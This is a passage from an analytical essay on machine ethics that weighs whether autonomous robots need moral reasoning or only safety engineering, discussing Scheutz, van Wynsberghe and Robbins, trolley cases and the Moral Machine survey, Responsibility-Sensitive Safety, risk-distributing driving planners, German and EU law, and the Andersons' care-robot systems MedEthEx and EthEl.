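Van Wynsberghe and Robbins direct much of their criticism at the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz. In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz argues that any ordinary decision can become morally charged, so that the robot may harm somebody whatever it does, even if it does nothing. Designers build in precautions for the situations they foresee, but they cannot foresee every use of a robot or everything that will happen around it.

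Some of his examples are weak. In one, a warehouse robot stops abruptly when a worker comes close, and the worker, who was about to dash past, runs into it. A robot that predicted the worker's path better would avoid the collision without any idea of right and wrong.

Another of his examples is harder for the safety engineer. A robot looks after a largely immobile patient at home. The patient is in severe pain and asks for medication. The robot must consult a remote supervisor before giving any, but the connection is down. The robot knows that the drug would do no harm. It has understood the situation correctly, yet its rules require it to leave the patient in pain.

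Scheutz works through what happens when designers try to repair a robot's rules one at a time. In this patient's case, the designers first forbid certain actions, including giving drugs without approval. The robot does nothing, and the patient suffers, so the designers forbid doing nothing as well. The robot must now choose the best action that is not forbidden, but every action open to it is forbidden, so the rule gives no answer.

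The designers could program the robot to fall back on whichever action scores highest by its usual measure of costs and benefits. But Scheutz points out that such a robot might find a badly wounded person and merely call for help, because carrying the person to hospital would use too much energy. The score therefore needs moral weights, and he doubts that designers could find suitable weights for every situation or that the robot could always calculate the score in time. He concludes that robots need to reason with explicit duties, norms and values, as Moor's explicit ethical agents do.

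These failed repairs show that a robot needs some way of ranking bad options, but not that it has to work out the ranking itself. Once somebody has foreseen that the connection might break, a doctor can authorise a fixed dose for mornings when it does, and the robot can follow that instruction. Scheutz's case therefore depends on situations that nobody has foreseen. This is the argument from complexity, which matters most for general-purpose robots.

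Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use kettles and alarm clocks to argue that Scheutz's claim leads to absurd conclusions. The objection doesn't apply to his claim, which is about robots that make decisions. He classes a coffeemaker as merely an ethical impact agent, and says that much of engineering involves making the benefits of such machines outweigh their harms.

A robot vacuum cleaner would have been a better example for the objection, because it chooses its own movements. Scheutz himself imagines one that starts up with a cat on top of it, and the cat gets hurt jumping off. A weight sensor would prevent this, and giving the vacuum cleaner moral principles would be excessive.

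Scheutz's claim is also about what *can* happen. If any decision can become morally charged, some robot will eventually face a choice that its rules handle badly. But safety is freedom from unacceptable risk, not from all risk, so a robot can still be safe if such choices are rare enough or cause little enough harm. To show that a robot is unsafe without moral reasoning, Scheutz would need an estimate of how often these choices arise and how much harm they cause, and he does not give one.

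Van Wynsberghe and Robbins quote Scheutz as saying that morally competent robots are "the only way to minimize human harm". In a draft of his chapter, the sentence includes the words "short of prohibiting the deployment of autonomous robots", though he thinks a ban is unrealistic. Their quotation omits these words, although limiting where machines work is half of their own remedy. Scheutz considers only a complete ban, not partial limits such as those that keep factory robots away from the public.

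### Whether automating a task hands over its moral side

Fossa argues more generally that if a task requires moral agency when a person does it, then giving the whole task to an autonomous machine gives the machine a moral role too. His main example is driving. Society could ban driverless cars, build them without regard to the moral side of driving, or build them to be morally sensitive, and Fossa prefers the last option. He also considers machines that freeze whenever a moral question arises, but thinks few people would want them.

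Fossa accepts that people can refuse to automate a task, but he thinks it naive to expect them to decide on purely moral grounds. In *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, Sison and Redín (2021) put more weight on refusal. They argue that nothing forces people to release driverless cars or autonomous weapons, and that the law could require a human in control.

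Even when people do automate the whole task, Fossa's conclusion does not follow. A human driver makes a moral judgment when deciding how much room to leave a cyclist. Automated driving still requires that judgment, but a company's engineers can make it once for every car in the fleet, and the cars then only have to keep the distance the engineers chose.

Fossa might accept this, because he uses "AMA" more broadly than most, to mean a tool that works within morally important limits and whose morality lies "entirely in our eyes and hands". A car that always keeps a safe distance from cyclists could meet that description, although Moor would call it an implicit ethical agent. Fossa's dispute with van Wynsberghe and Robbins on this point is partly about what "AMA" means.

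Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who also reply in Poulsen and colleagues, want robots to do more, by acting on an explicit ethical principle learned from cases on which ethicists agree. But they think robots lack the qualities that make people blameworthy, and they want a robot's designers and builders to take the blame for its bad behaviour. Their view therefore does not require that anyone can sensibly blame a robot.

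The Andersons also deny that ethics is only about preventing harm. A robot minding a small child might rightly push him over to stop him from running in front of a car. A simple rule against using force on children would prevent this rescue, although designers who thought of the case could add an exception. The Andersons would not let machines act alone where there is no consensus on what is right. Their argument is therefore strongest for cases that designers could not have listed beforehand but that informed people would agree on.

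Alan Winfield, a roboticist who has built small robots that act on ethical rules, agrees with much of the critique. He calls implicit ethical agents "not only inevitable but a good thing", but he doubts that it is wise to use explicit ones in the real world. He sees the explicit ones as experiments to find out whether a computer can model moral behaviour. In 2019 he knew of only a handful, all laboratory prototypes.

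The disagreement is therefore mainly about the unstated premise that people can settle the moral questions for any autonomous robot worth using. Hardly anyone denies that a machine such as Corti can work in a morally charged situation without a moral role. The two sides disagree about whether this will still be possible when robots carry out whole tasks with no one nearby. Formosa and Ryan think it will not always be. Their examples, as reported by Sison and Redín, include driverless cars and autonomous weapons, which may have to act before a person could decide.

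More examples of safe machines cannot prove the premise, because a single useful robot that people could not make safe in this way would refute it. An imagined dilemma does not refute it if designers could have dealt with the dilemma in advance. Even if a robot needed moral judgment, van Wynsberghe and Robbins could still answer that people should do without that robot, but they would then have to show that its danger outweighed its usefulness.

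### Allies with different reasons

The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, is willing to give up some of that help. She would keep robots out of any role that demands moral competence, such as choosing whom to kill in war, deciding when to restrain a child, and perhaps even tending a bar, since a bartender has to decide whom to stop serving. Her test is whether a task, unlike landing an aircraft smoothly, requires someone to interpret a social situation that has no single correct answer.

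Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would allow a robot into a care home as long as it had no moral role. Sharkey is stricter, because she doubts that a robot could care for someone well without moral understanding. Part of her case is that no artificial system had come close to human moral competence, but she was judging the machines of 2017, and newer ones need a fresh assessment.

In *Can robots be responsible moral agents?*, Sharkey (2017) gives a reason that would also apply to newer machines. She argues that people's concern for others grows out of having a living body that feels pain and becomes attached to its kin, and that a robot does not care even about losing one of its own wheels. She admits that it is hard to rule out a robot that learns morality in some other way.

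Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, are more concerned with responsibility. As Sharkey explains their position, computer systems are "human-tethered" because they never become completely independent of their designers. Someone who holds a door for a person carrying a package has done something kind, but an automatic door that does the same deserves no praise. The point applies to both simple and sophisticated software. They object to holding the robot, rather than its makers and users, responsible for the result, which is no reason to keep moral rules out of the robot's software.

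The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, as van Wynsberghe and Robbins summarise her, argues that robots should remain tools that serve people. Because people will own robots and decide what robots can do, she argues, people are responsible for them and should design them not to be moral agents. Bryson's advice is about what to build, whereas Johnson and Miller's point is about how to regard any robot that has been built. Fossa suspects neither Johnson nor Bryson would object to a tool that applied moral limits chosen by people.

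Keith Miller, Johnson's co-author, later worked with Marty Wolf and Frances Grodzinsky to set a test for whether a machine makes ethical decisions. According to Sharkey, a machine passes only if it can sense its surroundings, measure how acceptable the situation is, and reprogram itself to do better next time. The three applied the test to a robot of Winfield's that blocks other robots, used as stand-ins for people, from moving into a hole. Winfield and his co-workers had called this robot "minimally ethical". Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky deny that it makes ethical decisions, because it cannot reconsider its choices, and they want people to describe such machines as simply as possible.

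Their test measures ethical decision-making, not safety. A robot that passed it might be harder to keep safe, because its controller would keep rewriting itself and engineers would struggle to verify it.

### The word "moral"

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think calling a robot "moral" misleads people. They borrow a phrase from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who calls such words linguistic "Trojan horses" because they bring in human ideas that do not apply to the machine. A customer who hears that a robot is moral may believe it cares about her, and the manufacturer may profit from her mistake. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think machine ethicists should either explain what makes their machines moral as well as safe, or call them safe robots.

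The philosopher Erica Neely replies, in a paper by Poulsen and colleagues, that most ethical theories do not require feelings. Kant's, for example, applies to any rational being, so in principle a machine without feelings could follow it. This is a reasonable point about Kant, but the objection is about what customers infer from the word. Answering it would require evidence, and neither side cites a study of this.

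Fossa's reply is better. He imagines a very weak patient of sound mind who decides to stop eating, and a robot that keeps feeding her without injuring her. The robot is safe in the narrow sense, but many people would consider its behavior wrong, and calling it a "safe robot" leaves this out. Fossa would avoid the word "agent", which encourages people to imagine a person inside the machine, but he sees no good substitute for "moral".

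The objection to the label is therefore only a weak reason not to build these robots, though it is a good reason to advertise them honestly. Sharkey suggests, for instance, that the Andersons' work is really about patient reminders. One of their systems decides whether to remind a patient to take medicine and whether to report a refusal. Renaming the system would remove the misleading suggestion without changing its code.

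### Public trust

Some machine ethicists argue that people would trust robots more if the robots had moral competence. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whom or what the public would be trusting. To trust the algorithm, people need to be able to see how it works. To trust the designers, they need the designers to have a code of conduct, and to trust the development process, they need standards and certificates. All of these could be in place for a robot that has no moral reasoning.

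Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also argue that machine ethicists are inconsistent when they say that robots will need morality because nobody can predict what such complex machines will do, and then expect the public to trust them. Rosas answers that unpredictability is dangerous mainly in a machine that understands the world but has no moral guidance, so adding that guidance would make it more trustworthy. Neely points out that people trust one another without being perfectly consistent or transparent. Both replies remove the inconsistency, but neither shows that moral reasoning would increase trust in practice.

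There is little evidence on that question. Poulsen reports that a care robot that aimed to respect each user's values proved acceptable in his study of 102 people. But van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish what people accept from what deserves acceptance, and note that many people accept phones that track them. Winfield says only field trials could settle the matter. He expects an elderly person to trust a robot that can answer questions such as "what would you do if I fell down?" and then behaves as it said it would. A robot with fixed rules could also answer such questions and act as it said.

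Trusting a robot more would not necessarily make anyone safer. If calling a lifting robot "moral" led a nurse to supervise it less closely, patients could be at greater risk even though the robot had not changed.

### The proposed moratorium

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins end by asking policymakers and academics for a moratorium on selling robots "claiming to have ethical reasoning skills". The moratorium would protect the public from these products while letting research continue. Winfield replied in 2019 that this was premature, since nobody had begun to develop such robots commercially. If they ever became practical, he would want public consultation first, then tougher testing and closer oversight than other robots receive.

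The published case against the moratorium is that it would be too restrictive. If the danger is that buyers will misunderstand the word "moral", governments can regulate the labels and leave the robots on sale. Preventing informed adults from buying them would be paternalistic. It would also deprive people of any benefit the robots brought, which matters if, as Poulsen argues, there are too few human carers. These objections are persuasive when only the buyer is at risk, but weaker when a robot works among patients or pedestrians who did not choose it.

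As worded, the proposal applies to robots that *claim* to have ethical reasoning skills, so a company could avoid it by selling the same robot without the claim. A ban on the reasoning itself would be harder to avoid, but regulators would have to distinguish implicit from explicit agents, and the line between them is sometimes unclear.

A machine without moral reasoning is not always the safer choice, as one of van Wynsberghe and Robbins's own examples also shows. A woman who has been drinking tries to escape a violent partner by car, but a breath-testing lock detects the alcohol and the car will not start. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use the case to show how hard it would be to program the right response. But an ordinary lock with a fixed alcohol limit would trap her too, and the moratorium would not apply to it. Whoever sets the limit has to decide whether preventing drunk driving is worth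 the risk to someone in her position.

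## Emergencies in which someone must be put at risk

According to Formosa and Ryan, making a robot safe is not enough in three kinds of case. A robot may allow harm by doing nothing, as when somebody falls into a river and the robot stays on the bank. It may have to weigh one person's safety against another's, as when a car cannot avoid hitting somebody. Or safety may conflict with something else that matters, as when a patient refuses her medicine, a problem that arises mainly for care robots. They think a robot needs moral judgment in these cases only when leaving the decision to a human would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate.

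### Failing to rescue and choosing whom to treat

A robot that is merely safe will not push you into a river, but Formosa and Ryan point out that it will not try to pull you out either. Whether that makes it unsafe depends on what people were relying on it to do. A delivery robot that rolls past a drowning man leaves him no worse off than if it had not been there. Safety standards deal with the hazards that a machine creates, and this robot did not create the danger he is in. But if a swimming pool replaces its lifeguard with a robot, the swimmers are in more danger than before unless the robot can rescue them.

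Designers can specify a rescue like any other protective function. A pool robot could sound an alarm and release a float whenever a swimmer lay still underwater for ten seconds. The designers would have already judged that false alarms matter less than a drowning, and the robot would only have to detect the swimmer. Winfield, writing in Poulsen and colleagues, imagines someone stopping a child who is looking at her phone and about to walk into a hole. He says that the intention behind the act makes it moral, and that an ethical robot would embody its designers' good intentions. A pool robot with a fixed rule would embody them too.

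Rescue is harder when the robot cannot save everyone. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky object that making Winfield's hole-guarding robot more capable would help it save more people, but making it "more ethical" would not. Formosa and Ryan agree that robots should be capable, but reply that even a very capable robot will sometimes be able to save only one of two people. Their example is a robot triage nurse with more patients than it can treat.

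Human crews already make many of these choices by fixed rules. Under START, a protocol that many American ambulance services use after accidents with many casualties, responders first ask everyone who can walk to move aside. They open the airway of anyone who is not breathing, and treat those who still do not breathe as beyond help. Patients who breathe more than 30 times a minute, have no pulse at the wrist or cannot follow a simple command go first, and the others wait. A robot that could make these checks reliably could apply the same rules. The protocol includes a harsh moral judgment, that crews should not spend time trying to revive one person while others might die waiting, but its writers made that judgment before the accident.

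START does not choose between two patients in the same group. A hospital could add a tie-breaker, such as treating whoever arrived first or drawing lots. A human nurse might still notice something the rules leave out, for example that one of the injured is a surgeon who could help treat the others. Triage therefore supports Formosa and Ryan only to the extent that the rules keep leaving out important considerations like this one.

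### The car that has no time to ask

Formosa and Ryan's main example is driverless cars. However well engineers build a car, it may one day have to either carry on and kill several people or swerve and kill one. Philosophers call such situations trolley cases, after a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Whether the car should swerve is a moral question, and no human can answer it in time. At 50 km/h, a car covers 20 metres in less than one and a half seconds, too little time for a remote operator to understand the scene. Formosa and Ryan conclude that the car must make the moral choice itself.

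They are right about the time, but their conclusion does not follow, because people can decide what the car should do before it leaves the factory. Rosas, in Poulsen and colleagues, argues that the law should determine what a car does in a trolley case. As an implicit ethical agent, the car would work out the facts, such as who is where and whether it can stop, and then do what the law requires.

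Formosa and Ryan are closer to this view than their conclusion suggests. They leave open whether users, manufacturers or regulators should choose a car's ethical settings, and treat this as a question about how to build AMAs, not whether to. A car that followed a regulator's setting could therefore count as an AMA for them and as an implicit agent for Rosas, even though people would have made the same choice under either label.

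They also argue that a car could choose better than a human driver. A driver who suddenly has to hit either a tree or a child reacts by instinct, whereas a computer may have time to weigh moral considerations. But a car with a stored rule has much the same advantage, because somebody could think about the choice calmly beforehand.

To tell whether the car that counts pedestrians is making a moral judgment or carrying out a stored human decision, we can look at a case in which its rule no longer serves its purpose. Suppose a car counts everyone in its path, and must hit either one pedestrian or a parked car with three people inside. A car programmed only to hit the smaller number would kill the pedestrian. A car that also represented the reason for that rule, to do the least harm, could work out that the three people would probably escape with bruises, and hit the parked car. The first car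 is applying a stored decision, while the second is an explicit ethical agent, applying a human aim to a case that its designers may never have considered. Designers who did consider this case could get the same result by programming the first car to count likely deaths instead of people.

### Whether trolley cases matter

Johannes Himmelreich, in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), argues that trolley cases combine two assumptions that are hard to reconcile, that the car has lost too much control to stop and that it has kept enough to choose whom it hits. He also thinks they lead people to look for a moral answer when they need a political one, since citizens who disagree about ethics must share the same roads. He would rather study ordinary situations, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view, because they happen constantly. Noah Goodall, in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk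 Management* (2016), similarly proposes that designers consider how likely and how bad each outcome would be, since real cars face uncertain outcomes.

Geoff Keeling replies to such criticisms in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020). He argues that trolley cases can inform the design of cars even if cars never face them. A simplified case can vary one factor, such as the number of people at risk, while holding the others fixed, which can help show whether that factor matters morally.

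*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), an online survey, is the largest study of public opinion on these cases. It collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Participants saw 13 accidents per session and chose between two outcomes for each. In one accident, a car whose brakes have failed can kill three elderly people who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its three passengers. The software varied nine factors together, including the number of people, their age, sex and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. This let the researchers estimate how much each factor affected people's choices.

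The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. This preference was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a group that included most of Latin America.

The participants selected themselves by visiting the site. Awad and colleagues answer that the differences between countries match known cultural differences. That is some evidence that people answered sincerely, but it does not make them representative of their countries. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), objected that participants had no way to ask for equal treatment. Bigman and Gray's own studies offered that option, and most people wanted cars to ignore age, sex and status.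 The original survey also told participants exactly who would die, which a real car could not know.

We don't know how often real cars will face such dilemmas. Awad and colleagues note that drivers who die in crashes cannot report whether they faced one, and that survivors may not have realised it. They argue that people need to agree on what cars should do however rare the cases are. That may be right ethically but, as with Scheutz's dilemmas, if trolley cases were rare enough, a car could handle them by an arbitrary rule and still be safe.

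### Risk in ordinary driving

Cars divide risk between people on every journey, even when nobody gets hurt. Suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist on a road with oncoming traffic. In this invented example, a car that passes close to the cyclist hits the cyclist in 4 of every million passes and an oncoming car in 1. If it moves further out, it hits the cyclist in 1 of every million passes and an oncoming car in 2.

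| Position of the car | Cyclist collisions per million passes | Oncoming-car collisions per million passes | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Further out | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Further still | 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

Moving out reduces the total from 5 to 3 collisions per million passes but doubles the risk to people in oncoming cars. If a company's cars made 100 million such passes, they would hit about 300 fewer cyclists and 100 more oncoming cars. Nobody could predict who the extra victims would be. Most people would probably accept this trade, particularly since cyclists have no bodywork to protect them.

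The third position is more difficult. It has the lowest total, so a designer who wanted the fewest collisions would choose it, but one who wanted to share the risk more equally would choose the second. The car could also wait behind the cyclist, which might be safer for everyone but would delay its passengers and the traffic behind. A designer cannot determine from sensor data which of these is best, and one who never considers the question will still have given the car some position in the lane.

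### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Engineers can write such choices into software as fixed rules about the care a car owes to others. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed one such set, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology. They started from the legal duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could hurt others. Under their rules, a car must not run into the vehicle ahead, cut in recklessly, or force its way through even when it has priority. It must also take care where it cannot see far and avoid any accident that it can avoid without causing another.

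Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the aim as a mathematical proof that cars which obey the rules will not collide. For a car following another in the same lane, the proof requires a minimum distance of

*d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B*

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v_r* is the speed of the rear car and *v_f* that of the front car. The response time *ρ* is how long the rear car takes to start braking, and *a* is the most it might accelerate in that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. The last term is the distance that the front car needs to stop if it brakes at *B*, the hardest braking that the rear car has to allow for.

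Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared in that time, and then brakes at 4. If the front car might brake at 8, the rear car must stay about 40 metres behind. If designers assume that the front car will never brake harder than 6, the distance falls to 32 metres, and more cars fit on the road. But if the front car then brakes at 8, the proof no longer holds and the cars may collide. If the front car could stop instantly, the distance would have to be 65 metres.

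Setting *B*, like setting the margin for a robot arm, means weighing safety against efficiency, in this case the flow of traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set such values.

The rules also settle a moral question by assigning the duty to the rear car. If the front car also had to speed up when somebody approached too fast from behind, it might have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoid such conflicts by defining duties so that a car can deal with each of its neighbours separately, without weighing one neighbour's safety against another's.

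The rules require the car to avoid an accident only if it can do so without causing another. In a trolley case, this has the odd result that the car has no duty to swerve into one person to save five. The rules are designed to keep the car from causing accidents, but it may still be in one it did not cause. On a busy motorway, for example, it cannot stop other vehicles from hitting it.

### Planners that distribute risk

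Another approach is to have the car estimate everyone's risk and choose a path that distributes it acceptably. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) published software that does this in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. At each step, the planner generates many possible paths. For each path and each road user, it multiplies the probability of a collision by the likely harm. It estimates harm from speed, mass, the angle of impact and whether the person is inside a vehicle, but not from age or sex.

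The planner sets aside any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless no other path is available. It might therefore stay behind a cyclist when overtaking would be too dangerous. It then chooses the path with the lowest overall cost, taking account of travel time and comfort as well as risk. Four principles determine the cost of risk:

- The average risk should be low.
- Different people's risks should be similar.
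- The worst possible injury should be as mild as possible, however unlikely it is.
- Risk counts for less when the person exposed to it is responsible for it, for example by breaking traffic rules.

In the cyclist example, the principle of low average risk favours the third position and the principle of similar risks favours the second, so the planner's choice would depend partly on how much weight people had given each principle.

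Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, giving its principles equal weight. They compared it with a selfish planner that considered only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. The ethical and selfish planners both exposed everyone to less risk than the standard one did. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the car's own risk was about the same under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, but the risk to others was much lower, especially for pedestrians and cyclists.

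The evidence from simulated crashes was weaker. The two planners caused similar amounts of harm to people outside the car, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute partly to the small number of crashes. The researchers left out the principle about responsibility because the other vehicles did not react to the car.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, argue that a planner should also account for how predictable the car is to other people. Cutting in ahead of another car may look safe from the automated car's position but dangerous to the other driver if the automated car was in her blind spot. In 683 simulated scenarios, they compared a car that minimised only the risk from its own perspective with one that balanced that risk against the risk from other road users' perspectives. The second car took on 7.5% to 8.7% more risk,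 while the risk to each of the other road users fell by 8.4% to 22.3%. A car that accounted only for the other road users did worst overall, because it put itself in too much danger.

These percentages are changes in the risk the software calculated, not in injuries. The other vehicles again did not react to the car, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain other drivers were about its movements. Tolksdorf and colleagues also report a published criticism that the earlier planner takes some of its ethical principles out of context and that these principles can conflict in some scenarios.

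The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues is a better candidate for an explicit ethical agent than a car that counts pedestrians, because its program contains a term for fairness and its designers may have to run it to find out which path it will choose. But people chose its principles, and Geisslinger and colleagues want society to agree on the weights. The car calculates what those choices imply for each situation on the road, but it cannot assess whether the weights are right. In the simulations, even the selfish planner reduced everyone's risk compared with the standard one, so the results do not show that a car needs a principle of fairness to be safe.

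### What the law requires

In 2017 a German ethics commission published rules for automated driving that settle some of these choices. Awad and colleagues compare the rules with their survey results. The rules put human life above animal life, as most participants did. They leave open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. They also prohibit any distinction by personal features such as age, which conflicts with the participants' preference for sparing the young. Awad and colleagues expect a strong public backlash if a car sacrifices children under such a rule.

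Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required a car that drives without a human driver to have a system for avoiding accidents that gives human life the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one person or another, the system may not weigh them by personal characteristics. A 2022 EU regulation on approving fully automated vehicles has the same prohibition and adds that people outside the vehicle must not receive less protection than those inside. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead sets a general standard that these vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

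A car can obey the prohibition on using personal characteristics without moral reasoning if its engineers leave age and sex out of the software, as Rosas's proposal would suggest. The German and EU rules do not specify how much extra risk to an oncoming driver is acceptable to make a cyclist safer. Unless regulators set that limit, the engineers who program the car's position in the lane will set it.

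## Care robots and the wishes of the person cared for

Nearly all pedestrians and drivers want a driverless car not to hit them. People in care often want things that are bad for their health, or want no help at all, and a competent adult is normally entitled to either choice. A care robot can therefore meet every limit on force and speed and still treat its user badly. This makes care the hardest case for the view that a robot only needs to be safe.

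### Unhurt but wronged

The clearest example is Fossa's. A patient of sound mind has decided to stop eating, but her robot keeps feeding her. Nobody would report an injury, yet in many countries a nurse who fed her against her will would be committing assault. In the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, Fossa concludes that safety and morality only partly overlap, and adds that a "moral" robot might also be unsafe.

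The case shows that the robot does wrong, but not that it needs moral reasoning to do better. Most people would agree that this patient's refusal should stand, so designers could program the robot to stop feeding anyone who refuses.

It is harder to decide what a robot should do when a patient refuses medicine. Formosa and Ryan observe that a robot designed only for safety might try to ensure that a patient always takes her tablets, and so ignore her right to decline them. But a robot that gave up at the first "no" would also give poor care. A good nurse would ask why, and worry more about a missed dose of insulin than a missed antihistamine. The right response depends on what the medicine does, how late the dose is and why the patient is refusing.

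Van Wynsberghe and Robbins add the case of an elderly person at home who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. They doubt that anyone can say whether a good robot would fetch it. Machine ethicists gave them different answers. Poulsen would build the robot to put wellbeing ahead of pleasure. The Andersons would have it follow the doctor's instructions. The doctor might want the robot to call if the patient drinks more than a set amount, because heavy drinking could be a sign of depression or interfere with the patient's medicines.

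Neely thinks whether the robot should bring the wine depends on what the robot is for. If it is there only to help with physical tasks, it should bring the wine, just as a grabbing tool picks up whatever its owner reaches for. If the person has taken on the robot to look after his health, he has agreed in advance to some interference, so the robot should probably refuse. But she notes that patients may withdraw from treatment, and that comfort may matter more than health to someone who is dying.

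Each answer depends mostly on an earlier human decision, whether the designer's ranking of values, the doctor's instruction or the user's agreement. Under the Andersons' answer, a man whose robot reports his drinking to his doctor loses some privacy in his own home, even if he gets the wine. The Andersons do not discuss this loss.

A breath-testing ignition lock creates the same conflict in a car, because it protects people by overruling the driver. It could strand a woman who has been drinking and needs to escape a violent partner. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that a strict rule against drink-driving would keep the engine off, while a calculation of the overall good might start it, unless she would then crash and hurt two other people. Poulsen would keep moral reasoning out of the lock, because its main purpose is safety and either choice could do harm. Better reasoning would not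 help much anyway, because the lock can detect alcohol but not a violent partner, and any drunk driver could claim to be in danger. A button that connected her to someone who could release the lock would be more useful, if that person answered within seconds.

### How MedEthEx learns from cases

Michael and Susan Anderson described MedEthEx, one of their early systems, in 2006. The program advises health workers only on whether to accept a competent adult patient's refusal of a treatment they have recommended or try again to change the patient's mind.

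The program scores each option on three duties from medical ethics, which are to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good. A positive score means the option satisfies the duty, a negative score means it violates it, and the size of the score shows how strongly. The program then subtracts one option's scores from the other's. It uses cases in which the Andersons took the right answer as known to find conditions on these differences that hold whenever trying again is right and fail whenever it is wrong. This technique, called inductive logic programming, produces a rule that people can read.

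According to the rule that MedEthEx found, the worker should challenge a refusal if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause some harm or prevent a great deal of good. A decision is fully autonomous only if the patient understands the situation and is free enough from outside pressure and from influences such as pain or irrational fear. Suppose a man refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. Under the rule, the worker should accept his decision if he refuses because of a long-standing religious belief, even though he will probably die, but should challenge the refusal if it is based on a false rumour that the drug is poisonous.

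The dilemma allowed only 18 combinations of scores. MedEthEx learned its rule from four of them, and the rule then covered the other 14. The Andersons based the right answers on two philosophers' published discussion of similar cases and assumed that other experts in medical ethics would agree.

MedEthEx also leaves the hardest part of many cases to a person, who has to judge how autonomous the patient's decision is before the program can score it. That judgment decides the outcome for Fossa's patient, because the rule accepts her refusal once someone has entered that she is deciding freely and with full understanding.

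### From advice to action

EthEl, the Andersons' next prototype, acts by itself, using a learned principle. It reminds a patient to take medicine and, if the patient refuses, decides whether and when to notify an overseer, such as a doctor. Reminding too often is a nuisance, and notifying the overseer too early treats a competent adult like a child, but waiting too long could let the patient come to harm.

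The overseer first tells the system when the dose is due, how much harm missing it could do, how much benefit the patient would lose, and how many hours the harm and the loss of benefit would each take to develop. As time passes, the system raises the scores for notifying the overseer and lowers those for staying silent. It notifies the overseer when its principle first favours doing so.

In an invented example, a patient refuses a heart tablet due at 8:00. The doctor has rated the possible harm at 2 points, developing over four hours. Each hour, notifying the doctor gains half a point for avoiding harm and staying silent loses half a point, so the gap between them grows by 1. Notifying always loses 2 points for autonomy. Suppose the principle permits that loss once the gap on harm reaches 1 or the gap on benefit reaches 3. The system then contacts the doctor at 9:00. If the patient instead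 refuses a painkiller whose benefit is worth 1 point, and missing it does no harm, the gap on benefit never exceeds 2, so the system does not contact the doctor.

The Andersons later put a principle of this kind into Nao, a small humanoid robot. According to the trade site AZoRobotics, if a patient refused an essential medicine, the robot would insist or report the refusal to a person. The later robot has to choose among six actions and balance seven duties. In an example from 2017, the Andersons score each action on each duty at the moment a reminder falls due. The table leaves out three duties, including preventing harm, on which every action scores 0 at that moment. The totals are not part of the Andersons' method.

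| Action | Keeping commitments | Staying ready for work | Doing good | Respecting autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Remind the patient | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Engage with the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Warn the patient | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Notify the overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The robot reminds the patient, although adding up the scores would leave reminding tied with both recharging and looking for a task. Reminding scores 2 points higher than recharging on commitments and 2 points lower on readiness. The principle treats the commitment as more important, a priority learned from ethicists' judgments about other cases. Its priorities are therefore only as good as those judgments.

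*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes running this approach in both a simulated robot and a real one. The Andersons also tested principles that their software, GenEth, had extracted from ethicists' judgments. They put 28 multiple-choice questions to five ethicists, who agreed with the system on 123 of the 140 answers, or 88%. That is encouraging for a first test, but it measured agreement about written cases, not how well a robot looked after anyone.

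*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that instead of balancing several duties, a properly programmed machine may eventually need only one, to "satisfice expected welfare", which means securing an outcome good enough for the people affected. Designers would no longer have to rank duties, but they would face the same problem when defining welfare. If welfare means health, the robot should keep feeding Fossa's patient. If it includes living and dying by one's own choices, the designers still have to decide how much those choices count.

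Formosa and Ryan offer EthEl as an example of the kind of artificial moral agent needed when a patient refuses her medicine. EthEl is an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense, because it represents duties and uses them to choose. But the most it can do against the patient's wishes is contact a doctor, who then has to decide what to do about the refusal.

### Settling the values in advance

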